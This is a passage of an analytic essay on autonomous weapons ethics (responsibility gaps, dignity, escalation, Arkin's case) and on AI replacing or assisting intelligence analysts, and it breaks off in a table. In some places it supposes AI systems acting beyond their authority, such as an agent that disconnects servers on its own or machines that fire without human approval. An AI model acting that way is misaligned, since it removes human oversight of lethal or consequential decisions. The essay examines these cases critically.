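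Proportionality judgments are harder to test than target identification. Engineers can inspect an object to check whether a classifier correctly identified it as a tank or a tractor, but they have no such check on whether twelve civilian deaths would be excessive for the destruction of a bridge. They can only measure how often the machine agrees with experienced officers, who may disagree with one another. A machine might apply a limit on civilian harm more consistently than officers do, but people would have to set the limit and defend it.

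### Who answers for a machine's killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It acts for reasons, perhaps to avoid the burden of guarding prisoners or to avenge other robots. A person who did this would be tried for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be tried for what the aircraft did.

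1. Fighting a just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for choices that the machine learned to make by itself.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for choices that the order did not determine.
4. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow argues that respect for the people an army kills requires someone to answer for their deaths. Killing them without this treats them "like vermin", he writes, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. One objection is that a state can investigate, apologise and pay compensation even if no individual was at fault. Sparrow accepts that every war has fatal accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible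 person. Having to pay compensation gives a government a reason to improve the weapon, but the relatives still don't learn why somebody thought the death was justified.

Sparrow agrees that careless programmers are responsible for what their carelessness causes. He compares careful programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their grown children do after leaving home. The comparison is weak because parents cannot choose to have a child who becomes a predictable adult, while a company can decline to sell an unpredictable weapon and an army can decline to buy it. Releasing the weapon anyway may be the wrong that people should answer for. Sparrow could reply that recklessness deserves less blame than a massacre, but criminal law already distinguishes reckless killing from murder and still holds reckless killers responsible.

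Armies usually say that the commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Asaro fears that autonomous weapons would undermine this doctrine and shield commanders. The doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine commits none because it has no guilty mind. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly, for example with launching an attack that the commander knew would be indiscriminate. They would have a case if test reports had revealed the weapon's fault, but probably not if nobody had known about it.

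In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers much of Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the person has volunteered, but it doesn't make the person guilty of the machine's choice. The proposal would do the most good before any strike, because a general who must answer for a weapon has a reason to read its test results and the power to cancel the weapon.

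Another danger is that the wrong person takes the blame, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes with the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it. The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were at risk of being blamed in this way, because they had little time to act and were inadequately trained.

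The officer on night duty is in the same position. If the building turns out to contain a family, the log will show that officer's approval, but not the commander who allowed two minutes or the officials who accepted the software's error rate. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a fighter pilot who relies on software to mark aircraft as friendly or hostile is still responsible if the software is wrong. Adding a person to the loop can therefore fill a responsibility gap by making that person a scapegoat. A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they controlled: the officer for reading the file, the commander for the time limit, and the officials for fielding the software.

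Sparrow last considers whether the machine itself could be held responsible. He thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that a machine able to suffer in the relevant sense would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be as serious as sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes his claim that nobody could punish a machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects, more damagingly, that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the decisions are not really the machine's, they belong to the people who built and sent it.

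Sparrow gives the example of child soldiers, whom adults do not fully control but who are too young to bear full responsibility. Most people still blame the adults who armed the child, and recruiting children under 15 is itself a war crime. The example suggests that sending an agent to fight when nobody can control it or hold it responsible is a serious wrong, and that the people who send it are to blame.

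Sparrow also concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The same is true of drones that hunt tanks within set limits, so his argument gives little reason to ban them but a strong reason to assign responsibility for each part of the decision before launch. The tracing condition in theories of meaningful human control has a similar requirement.

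### Dignity, and some older weapons

The philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro as writing that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him but questions this line of reasoning. Human Rights Watch objects that such machines cannot understand the value of a human life and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

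1. Whoever or whatever decides to kill a person must be able to grasp what that person's life is worth.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot grasp it.
3. So a person whom such a weapon selects and kills suffers a wrong in addition to death, even if the killing was accurate and lawful.

Armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually, which makes the opening premise hard to defend as it stands.

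| Weapon | What a person decides | What settles who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | To mine this path | Who steps on it, perhaps years later |
| Artillery | To shell this position now | Who is there when the shell lands |
| Cruise missile | To strike this building | Who is inside |
| Autonomous weapon that hunts people | To search this area for people who match a profile | Whom the software matches |

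If dignity requires that a person weigh each victim's life before an attack, artillery is as wrong as a killer robot, yet hardly any defender of the dignity argument wants to ban artillery. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's article of the same name, makes this objection and calls the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that their opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

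Defenders of the dignity argument can adopt a narrower premise, that a person must judge the particular target. An officer who orders shelling has judged that the people in that position, at that time, are a lawful target. With a mine, or a weapon that hunts people by profile, a person has judged only a type of victim. Sparrow's 2007 article treats mines this way, as weapons for which nobody decides who dies. The narrower premise rules out mines and autonomous weapons that hunt people, but not artillery or missiles. This position is coherent, but most states that banned anti-personnel mines did so mainly because mines kill and maim civilians long after a war. Their ban is therefore poor evidence that a separate wrong to dignity exists.

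Dignity alone also doesn't explain why the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks but not people. A tank has a crew, and an autonomous attack on it involves no more consideration of their lives than an attack on a soldier on foot would. The distinction does make sense as protection for civilians and for soldiers who surrender.

A weapon's inability to grasp the worth of a life may not matter if the commander who launched it can grasp it. Sparrow takes this objection seriously in *Robots and Respect*, and thinks the strongest form of the dignity argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that people use to kill, then what respect for an enemy requires is largely a matter of convention, as it is with the treatment of the dead. He still thinks a requirement based on convention is enough to justify a ban.

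People can also kill without thinking about a life's worth, like a reviewer who approves a name after 20 seconds. Supporters of the dignity argument reply that such a reviewer at least could have thought about it, and that this capacity leaves room for mercy. That is as much a reason to give officers time to think as it is to have them make the decision. The dignity argument is strongest in policing, the setting Heyns had in mind. Police may generally use lethal force only against someone who presents an immediate threat to life, so somebody has to assess that individual at that moment. The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because they are fighters, without such an assessment.

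### Escalation at machine speed

The escalation argument is about what happens when autonomous weapons meet each other.

1. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to one another within seconds.
2. Their reactions could turn an error or a minor clash into a battle that neither government wanted.
3. Leaders could not understand the exchange and stop it in time.
4. So people should keep the decision to open fire wherever it could start or widen a war.

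Asaro compares this to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, in the Dow Jones index. The article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that campaigners should put dignity first, but it also lists escalation and failures "cascading at machine speed" among the strategic and military concerns.

Armies can partly choose how quickly their weapons respond. For example, an army can program a border patrol drone to retreat when fired on, and can accept losing it because nobody is aboard. Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots*, however, that armies will not keep choosing restraint, because once one side has weapons that fight faster than people can decide, a side that waits for human approval loses the exchange. Each side therefore has a strong incentive to remove the delay. Rivals could still agree to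 keep such weapons away from a border, although neither could easily check the other's software.

People also start battles by mistake, even when software is not at fault. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their ship's computer had identified correctly. A machine has no pride or career to protect. But human mistakes tend to differ from ship to ship, while identical drones with identical software may all make the same mistake at the same time. If the enemy's drones return fire, they will be responding to a mistake as if it were an attack.

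Automatic limits could stop an exchange of fire even if leaders could not. During the Flash Crash, a five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped to end the fall in prices. War is harder to pause because no third party can halt both armies the way a market operator can halt all trading, and a ship's sinking can't be cancelled afterwards as a trade can. Each side can limit only its own weapons, for example to a fixed number of shots before they need new orders.

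The argument supports keeping people in charge of the first shot in a crisis and of any attack on forces that the enemy would fear to lose, such as missile submarines. It does not support human approval of every shot, because some weapons, such as a ship's close-in gun that destroys incoming missiles, are unlikely to start a war.

### Arkin's case for the machine

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, starts from how badly people behave in war. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by unnecessarily hitting someone or damaging property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and more than a third of each group would allow torture in some circumstances. Forty-five per cent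 of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

Arkin gives six reasons why robots might eventually do better than human soldiers. They need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when a target is uncertain. They may have better sensors. Engineers can build robots that have no fear, anger or frustration. Robots need not distort new information to fit what they already expect, as he thinks the crew of the Vincennes did. They can combine more information than people can, and do it faster. A robot that works alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of those crimes. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* adds that a commander can sacrifice a robot to protect civilians, because it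 has no inherent right of self-defence.

He hopes for robots that obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and calls this goal "worth pursuing vigorously". If such robots existed, one could easily argue that there is a duty to use them.

1. Attackers must choose feasible means that reduce harm to civilians.
2. In some missions, a machine would wrongly harm fewer civilians than soldiers would.
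3. The army has the machine and can complete the mission with it.
4. So in those missions the army ought to use the machine.

Under the law of precautions, a commander who has both a guided and an unguided bomb should normally use the guided one near a hospital if that reduces the expected harm. If an autonomous weapon were as clear an improvement, refusing to use it out of respect for human judgment would mean accepting additional deaths among civilians who had no say in that decision.

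The survey Arkin cites records what American troops said about themselves in a long counterinsurgency, but it does not measure how a machine would have behaved there. Arkin writes that it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed. He lists unsolved problems, including how to build software that can tell combatants from non-combatants and how to assign responsibility clearly. According to Ethik und Militär (2014), he also acknowledges objections such as a lower threshold for going to war, mission creep and weak cybersecurity. He favours a moratorium until it is clearer whether the humanitarian benefits are achievable.

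Several of Arkin's six reasons do not require a machine that decides to fire. A soldier can use better sensors, an unarmed camera can report crimes, and a pilot who flies a drone from another continent is in no danger. Autonomy mainly adds freedom from emotion, greater speed and the ability to continue without a radio link. Even the lack of emotion has drawbacks. Arkin mentions wars in which commanders demanded a high body count or killed civilians because it was useful. Unless somebody had programmed it to refuse, a machine with neither anger nor reluctance would carry out a massacre that some soldiers would not.

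*Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, and that routine and authorisation from above wear down moral restraint. Arkin himself gives this some support when he describes the "numbed killing" of drone crews who attack from thousands of miles away. He concludes that armies need to restrain the technology, but the numbing could equally be a reason to keep the people who use it close to the consequences.

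In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow objects to the standard of doing better than people typically do. He calls it essentially consequentialist, meaning it judges conduct by its results. A soldier who shoots a prisoner cannot defend himself by showing that his unit kills fewer civilians than average. The objection is decisive against a commander who knows that a weapon cannot recognise surrender and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender. It is less convincing against a commander who chooses between two lawful means, expects some mistakes from both, and picks the one that makes fewer.

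### A hundred strikes

Suppose people carry out 100 strikes and a machine carries out another 100 with the same kinds of target, information and time. The people wrongly hit civilians seven times and the machine four times.

Real results like these would prove little, because chance could easily produce a gap of three. Testers would need roughly 900 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 7 and 4 per cent. Suppose, then, that 7 and 4 per cent are the true long-run rates.

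The judgment argument is much weaker for these missions. If machines lacked the judgment that distinction requires, they should make more mistakes than people, but the machine makes fewer. The point about proportionality still has some force, because somebody had to decide which strikes counted as wrong. If the figure of four includes strikes with excessive civilian harm, it depends on people's judgment of what was excessive.

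A low error rate does not determine who is responsible for the four strikes that went wrong, so it does not answer the responsibility argument. But the army can settle who is responsible before the first launch. If it can name people who understood the machine's error rate and chose to accept it, Sparrow's objection gives no reason to prefer seven wrong strikes to four. Otherwise, the families bereaved by those four strikes still have a grievance, even though three other families were spared.

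No error rate can refute the dignity argument, because it is not a claim about performance. But it applies less to the civilians than it first appears to. When people strike a house by mistake, they do not weigh the lives of the family inside, because they do not know the family is there. The civilians in all eleven wrong strikes die without anyone having considered their worth. The argument therefore mainly concerns the fighters whom the machine identified correctly, and its defenders have to say that sparing those fighters an indignity justifies three more wrong strikes on civilians. Few people would accept that trade if both groups were the same size and the fighters were going to die either way.

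The escalation argument concerns a kind of performance that counting strikes cannot measure. If the machine added a one-in-a-million chance per strike of starting a war that killed a million people, 100 strikes would cause 100 deaths on average. That would outweigh the benefit of three fewer wrong strikes unless each of those would have killed more than 33 people. No test could measure a risk that small, so governments have to estimate it from the circumstances. The risk is probably negligible in a war already under way against an enemy without nuclear weapons, but may be serious in a crisis between nuclear powers.

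The total number of strikes matters as well. At a 4 per cent error rate, 175 strikes produce seven wrong ones, as many as 100 strikes at a 7 per cent rate. If cheap and safe machines cut the error rate from 7 to 4 per cent but led the army to strike more than 75 per cent more often, civilians would be worse off than before, even though each strike was less likely to be wrong.

So Arkin is right about a limited case. A commander would need a very good reason to send soldiers instead of machines if these rates held, the list of necessary strikes was fixed, people answered for the results and there was no serious danger of escalation. But the experiment does not include a third option, in which a person uses the machine's sensors and warnings but keeps the decision. That person might make fewer mistakes than either the machine or a soldier without it.

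### What the public accepts

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The last column below is a simple average of the nine national means.

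| Use of AI | Type in the survey | Britain | United States | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
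| Identifies potential targets for air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, fully autonomous | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses below the non-lethal ones on average, and fully autonomous lethal force lowest. Its mean rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Yet respondents in every country agreed on average that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with means from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Many people apparently accept this principle but still find a particular system tolerable. The question's wording may have made the system seem more acceptable, since it described a "defence system"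 on a battlefield.

The survey is better evidence about lethality than about degrees of automation. The uses differ both in their tasks and in how much the software decides, and only the last one explicitly excludes a person. Suggesting attack options counts as "human in the loop", but the question doesn't mention a person approving them. The fall from 4.92 to 4.51 for the last use therefore shows discomfort with removing people, while the smaller differences among the other uses may have other causes.

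Support for military uses of AI was much higher among people who expected AI to benefit society and among those more willing to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with support for the six uses overall, though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous one. People who worried about AI's risks were slightly more supportive, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less so. This may be because people who think AI is dangerous don't want only their enemies to have it. The survey can't show whether any of these attitudes caused the others.

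The survey's respondents were adult internet users, and some had no settled view. In France, 28.5 per cent answered "cannot assess" throughout, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Fieldwork ended on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on the school in Minab, so most of the answers predate that news. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or Iran, where people have more reason to think about being attacked.

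Public opinion has some bearing on the moral arguments. If Sparrow is right that respect for an enemy is partly a matter of convention, what people find disrespectful is evidence about that convention. The Martens clause in the law of war, which covers situations that no treaty addresses, also refers to "the dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite surveys in support of a ban. These results would help them moderately against fully autonomous killing and almost not at all against software such as Maven.

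A survey cannot establish whether a machine identifies targets accurately or whether killing by machine is wrong. People in this survey also did not have to choose between seven wrong strikes by soldiers and four by a machine. Someone who rated the autonomous system at 2 might have objected on principle or assumed that it would kill more civilians. Better test results would give that person a reason to change the rating only in the second case.

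## What it means for AI to support workers instead of replacing them

The comparison of a hundred strikes did not include a person who uses the machine's sensors and warnings but still makes the decision. Officials promise much the same arrangement in offices, where far more people work with AI than in targeting cells, and they usually describe it as supporting people instead of replacing them. It is hard to hold anyone to that promise because software can replace a task, a job, a judgment or an authority, and an agency can leave one of these to people while losing another.

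### Task, job, judgment and authority

A task is a piece of work, such as translating an intercepted phone call. A job is a paid post made up of many tasks. A judgment is a conclusion reached by weighing evidence, such as that the caller was joking. Authority is the recognised power to take an action, such as releasing a report or approving a strike.

Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better while the person keeps the judgment and the authority. Substitution means using AI to do what a person did, so that the person's task, job or decision disappears. The two overlap, because augmentation usually involves some substitution. For example, an analyst who reads Russian slowly no longer has to translate once AI does it instantly, and may judge the material better as a result.

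| Arrangement | What people keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcribes calls, and an analyst studies the transcripts | Jobs, judgment, authority | A task |
| Half the analysts leave, and the rest do careful work with better tools | Judgment, authority | Half the jobs |
| An officer approves recommendations without time to examine them | Job, authority | Judgment |
| An analyst doubts a report that software has already sent out | Job, judgment | Authority |

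Protecting workers' jobs is different from keeping people in charge of decisions. An agency could protect jobs and still let a night-duty officer approve strikes after a glance, or keep people in charge of decisions and still dismiss half its analysts. CIA Director John Ratcliffe told a technology conference in June that "only people can decide which path to follow", according to CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026). That principle protects people's authority, but perhaps only at the top, since a president who picks one of three options has made the decision even if software wrote all three.

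### From Licklider to the Turing trap

The idea of a working partnership between people and computers goes back to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later ran the Pentagon's research on computing. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. In one of his examples, a military commander who had to wait days for a programmer and a printout would find the battle over before the planning had properly begun.

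Licklider thought the partnership between people and computers might be temporary. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980, and he accepted that they might eventually do most thinking better than people.

His division of labour works best when the routine part requires no judgment. Plotting a graph requires almost none, although someone who plots it by hand may notice a strange point that a program would smooth away. Searching for intelligence reports requires more, because it involves choosing which evidence to consider.

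In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued for partnership even where a machine could do the work alone. He wrote that machines built to imitate workers can replace them, which lowers their wages and bargaining power, while machines that let workers do something new make them more valuable. He also argued that imitation limits what technology achieves. In his example, if the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pots and leisure but no modern medicine. Brynjolfsson accepted some automation but thought there was too much of it, which he blamed on tax rules and the habits of engineers and managers.

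Bargaining power matters in an intelligence agency too, although wages are not the main concern there. An agency that needs its analysts has to listen when they refuse to change an unwelcome conclusion. President Trump and Ratcliffe have vowed to root out an alleged left-wing tilt in intelligence, according to a Politico report that Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). Officials would have to persuade or remove a hundred analysts to shift their conclusions, and others would notice, but they could shift one model's drafts by having someone edit its instructions. Nobody has reported such an edit, and a model could have a real bias that needs correcting. Still, the ease of editing a model's instructions is a reason to keep enough analysts who could write the papers themselves.

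CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* applies Licklider's argument to today's intelligence agencies. It argues that AI cannot reproduce everything that goes into strategic analysis, but that analysts with fewer tasks and better data will have more room to apply their expertise. They will have that room only if managers let them keep the time the software saves.

### "Coworkers" and a "minimal" workforce

The CIA's plans do not settle who gets those hours. Deputy Director Michael Ellis promised in April 2026 that AI coworkers would not think for analysts. He also said the AI would flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and "help draft key judgments", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

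The last item is hard to reconcile with the promise. Key judgments are the main conclusions at the top of an intelligence assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. If an analyst has reached a conclusion and uses the software to help word it, the software is editing. But if the software proposes the conclusion, it does part of the analysis, and the analyst starts from its answer. Using the same software to check the draft against the standards makes this worse, because a model that missed something when writing the draft may also miss it when checking.

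Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Politico called the intelligence report autonomous, and Semafor made the strongest claim in its headline, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, connects the report with the Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies. If that is right, the software may have written up what a source said, which requires less judgment than assessing what it means. None of these accounts establishes whether anyone checked the report before it went out.

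On 8 September Ellis said that in five years he wants "an elite workforce" that is also "a minimal workforce", with more technical training than today's, according to MeriTalk. He added that the CIA was meeting its hiring goals and taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director* reports that in the same speech he said he also wants "more aggressive operations".

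Ellis's two speeches are logically compatible, because in April he described how each analyst works and in September he described how many people the agency employs. He gave no figure for "minimal", and in the published remarks he did not attribute it to AI. He may have meant fewer layers of management, since Ratcliffe complains that the agency used to value process over speed. But if operations are growing while the agency as a whole is to be minimal, the cuts have to come from somewhere else, and analysis is an obvious candidate. The speeches would conflict in practice if the CIA cut analysts faster than software reduced the work that requires them.

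Supporters of radical change can answer that keeping every post would not save the analysts either. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in the agency's own journal that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete "before it knows it" (*Software-Defined Intelligence*). The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* points out that the agencies supply a shrinking share of the information that reaches decision-makers. A minister who can get a plausible answer from a commercial chatbot in a minute may not wait a week for a better one. This is a strong argument for speed but a weaker one for a small staff, because an agency's advantage over the chatbot is secret information and people able to vouch for it.

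### Cyber crews and staff officers

Wanda Jones-Heath, the Air Force department's principal cyber adviser, told a conference on 14 October that AI can present the data, but "the human must always make a decision" (MeriTalk). She was talking about security operations centres, where crews watch networks for intruders and AI can pick out suspicious behaviour.

Taken literally, Jones-Heath's rule would forbid an ordinary firewall, which blocks connections without human approval each time. The rule makes more sense if it allows software to block traffic once a person has decided what kinds to block. An agent that chose on its own which server to disconnect would still break the rule, even when a quick disconnection would have saved the network. Jones-Heath also wants crews to keep practising their work without AI so that their skills don't fade. Crew members who can no longer read network traffic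 have no basis for their own judgment, even if they still have the authority to respond.

A September article in War on the Rocks has a more detailed plan for the Pentagon's action officers, the staff who write its papers, prepare its briefings and coordinate between its offices. The writer, who did this work at the Pentagon, at the White House and in intelligence, divides it into five stages.

| Stage | What software would do | What stays with people |
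|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Start predictable tasks on time; prompt executives to complete vague ones | Owning the task |
| Assignment | Send the task to the right office | Reviewing tasks that fit no office |
| Analysis | Break the problem into parts; argue against the plan | Framing the problem first |
| Deliverable | Turn instructions into a paper; adapt talking points to a speaker | Knowing what the organisation can afford and accept |
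| Implementation | Collect updates and combine them into a status report | Pressing for the result |

The article applies the plan to a real failure. A departing deputy had ordered staff to merge operational and intelligence reports into a new decision-support tool, in a memo that listed no contact person. The order spent weeks in the wrong offices, depended on equipment that didn't exist and had no oversight body. According to the article, software could have improved the routing and analysis but would not have rescued the project, and too much automation might have made a bad idea look official.

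This plan is better than most because it gives software tasks rather than the whole job. Its weak point is routing, which the writer considers the clearest case for automation. The choice of office also determines who can object. If software sends a surveillance proposal to the technology office, where it fits, nobody will flag it for review, and the lawyers may never see it. An agency could fix this with a short list of subjects that always go to a second office.

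The writer also hopes that several agents working at once will replace the current sequence of steps. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), in the CIA's journal, proposes something similar for intelligence work, with collection, analysis and distribution happening at the same time. Working in sequence is slow, but each handover gives someone a chance to stop the work, so anyone who removes the handovers has to decide where else people will be able to stop it.

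### What an analyst must be able to defend

In *AI and Expertise*, William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Decision-makers can't attend a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an agency. An analyst who passes the sense-making on to software delegates it a second time. The arrangement still works if the decision-maker can ask "How do you know?" and somebody can answer.

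Directive 203 sets nine standards for the intelligence agencies' analysis. Three of them are the hardest to meet when analysts use software. Suppose a model drafts an assessment that one country is unlikely to attack its neighbour within a month, and an analyst signs it.

Checking the draft's *sourcing* means opening the reports it cites, because a summary can hide repetition. The draft may cite four reports that agree, but if three repeat the same news story and the fourth comes from an agent who has been wrong before, it has only two sources, and one is poor.

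*Uncertainty* has two parts, which the directive keeps separate. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. Confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might put the chance at 30 per cent with low confidence because the country's leaders stopped using the phones that the agency taps. When a language model writes "unlikely", the word fits the sentence but may not reflect a sound estimate, unless someone has tested the model's forecasts. The analyst has to be able to explain why the estimate is 30 per cent rather than 10 or 60.

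For *alternatives*, the analyst must be able to explain what else could account for the evidence and what further evidence would support each explanation. Troops returning to barracks may mean that the crisis is over, or that their commanders want the neighbouring country to lower its guard. Software can help by producing ten explanations in seconds. But generative models also produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, according to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), and the confident language of their assessments can give analysts an illusion of understanding. An analyst still needs to know the country well enough to reject most of them.

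The analyst could ask the model to explain its draft. The explanation would be newly generated text, though, and might not reflect how the model produced the draft. The analyst could use it to decide what to check, but would still need to do the checking.

Agencies haven't settled how to apply these standards to machine-written text. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI's contributions. The open questions it lists include how much confidence to attach to a machine's finding and how to tell readers which parts were a person's judgment.

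Better records of analysts' reasoning would help. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes using AI to record the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases the analyst suspected in a source, which it says are usually left out of the report. Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst, would also record what AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected (ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*). The idea is sound, although Suitor has an interest in promoting it because he works for a company that sells AI to intelligence agencies. But a log may show that an analyst accepted a proposal when the analyst only clicked a button without evaluating it.

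### Four offices

Suppose two analysts replace a team of ten after software takes over finding material and drafting papers. The ten wrote 20 papers in a 40-hour week, spending 20 hours on each: 15 finding material and drafting, and 5 weighing the evidence. Checking the software's work takes three hours per paper. To keep five hours for weighing the evidence, analysts would need eight hours per paper, or 160 hours for all 20, which would take four analysts a week. Two analysts have only four hours per paper, which leaves one hour for weighing the evidence after the checking.

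The agency has replaced eight of its ten analysts and, without deciding to, most of the human judgment in their work. It has also lost the chance for analysts to disagree. One of the ten might have known that a certain source invents things, whereas a mistaken assumption in the model's output can run through all 20 papers. The two analysts who sign the papers will formally answer for errors, but the manager who set their number at two deserves much of the blame. Branch chiefs have always signed work they didn't do, but they could question the person who had read the sources, and the two analysts have nobody to question.

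The eight who left may also have included the people who would have succeeded the two. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and warned designers not to interfere with how expertise develops.

**AI drafts and an analyst edits.** Every job can survive this arrangement, though the software takes over the task of drafting. Whether it also takes over the judgment depends largely on the order of work. An analyst who has already read the main reports and reached a view can use the draft simply to save typing. An analyst who starts with the draft will correct errors on the page but may not notice what is missing, such as the fact that identical troop movements last year turned out to be an exercise. Automation bias makes such omissions easier to miss. The analyst is responsible for the paper, which is fair if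 the agency allowed enough time to read the sources. Like a targeting officer who records a judgment before seeing the software's score, the analyst can write down the main conclusion and the two most important reports before opening the draft.

**AI filters out material that no analyst will see.** Suppose a million items arrive in a day and 200 of them matter. The software passes 1,000 to the analysts, including 190 of the 200. That is far better than reading 1,000 items at random, which would probably turn up none of the 200. Even before AI, analysts used keyword searches and nobody read most of what arrived. The NSA has good reason to want such help. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster".

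But software has replaced a judgment about relevance, and the ten lost items are very hard to find. Checking 1,000 of the 999,000 rejected items at random would give about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one of the ten. A better test is to feed in items that analysts already know to be important and count how many get through. Testers should include unusual items, since a filter trained on past successes may reject the first sign of something new.

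When a filter hides an item from an analyst, the official who chose the filter's threshold and decided how to test it can fairly be held responsible for the miss, but the analyst can't. Readers should also know that software selected the evidence, because "we have seen no sign of an attack" is less reassuring when a program decided what anyone saw.

**Translations go out unreviewed.** The NSA's software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief, so analysts can focus on the few relevant intercepts among millions. No agency could hire enough linguists to translate them all, and without the software most would go untranslated.

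An unreviewed machine translation becomes a problem when someone acts on it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that showed him beside a bulldozer. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. A linguist would have corrected the translation, and in a harder case might also have noted a joke, a dialect or an inaudible phrase. Without a linguist's review, readers don't get that judgment, and they can't tell it is missing because the translation is fluent and they take it for the speaker's own words.

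Whoever allowed the translation to be released without review should answer for the error, along with anyone who used it for an arrest or a strike without asking for a check. Labeling the text "machine translation" and linking to the original recording would take almost no effort. Requiring a linguist to listen to the recording before anyone detains or attacks a person would take more effort, but would apply to only a small fraction of the calls.

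### A test for an emptied role

An inspector can find out whether AI has supported a role or taken over its substance by choosing ten recent products at random and discussing them with the person whose name is on them.

| Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|
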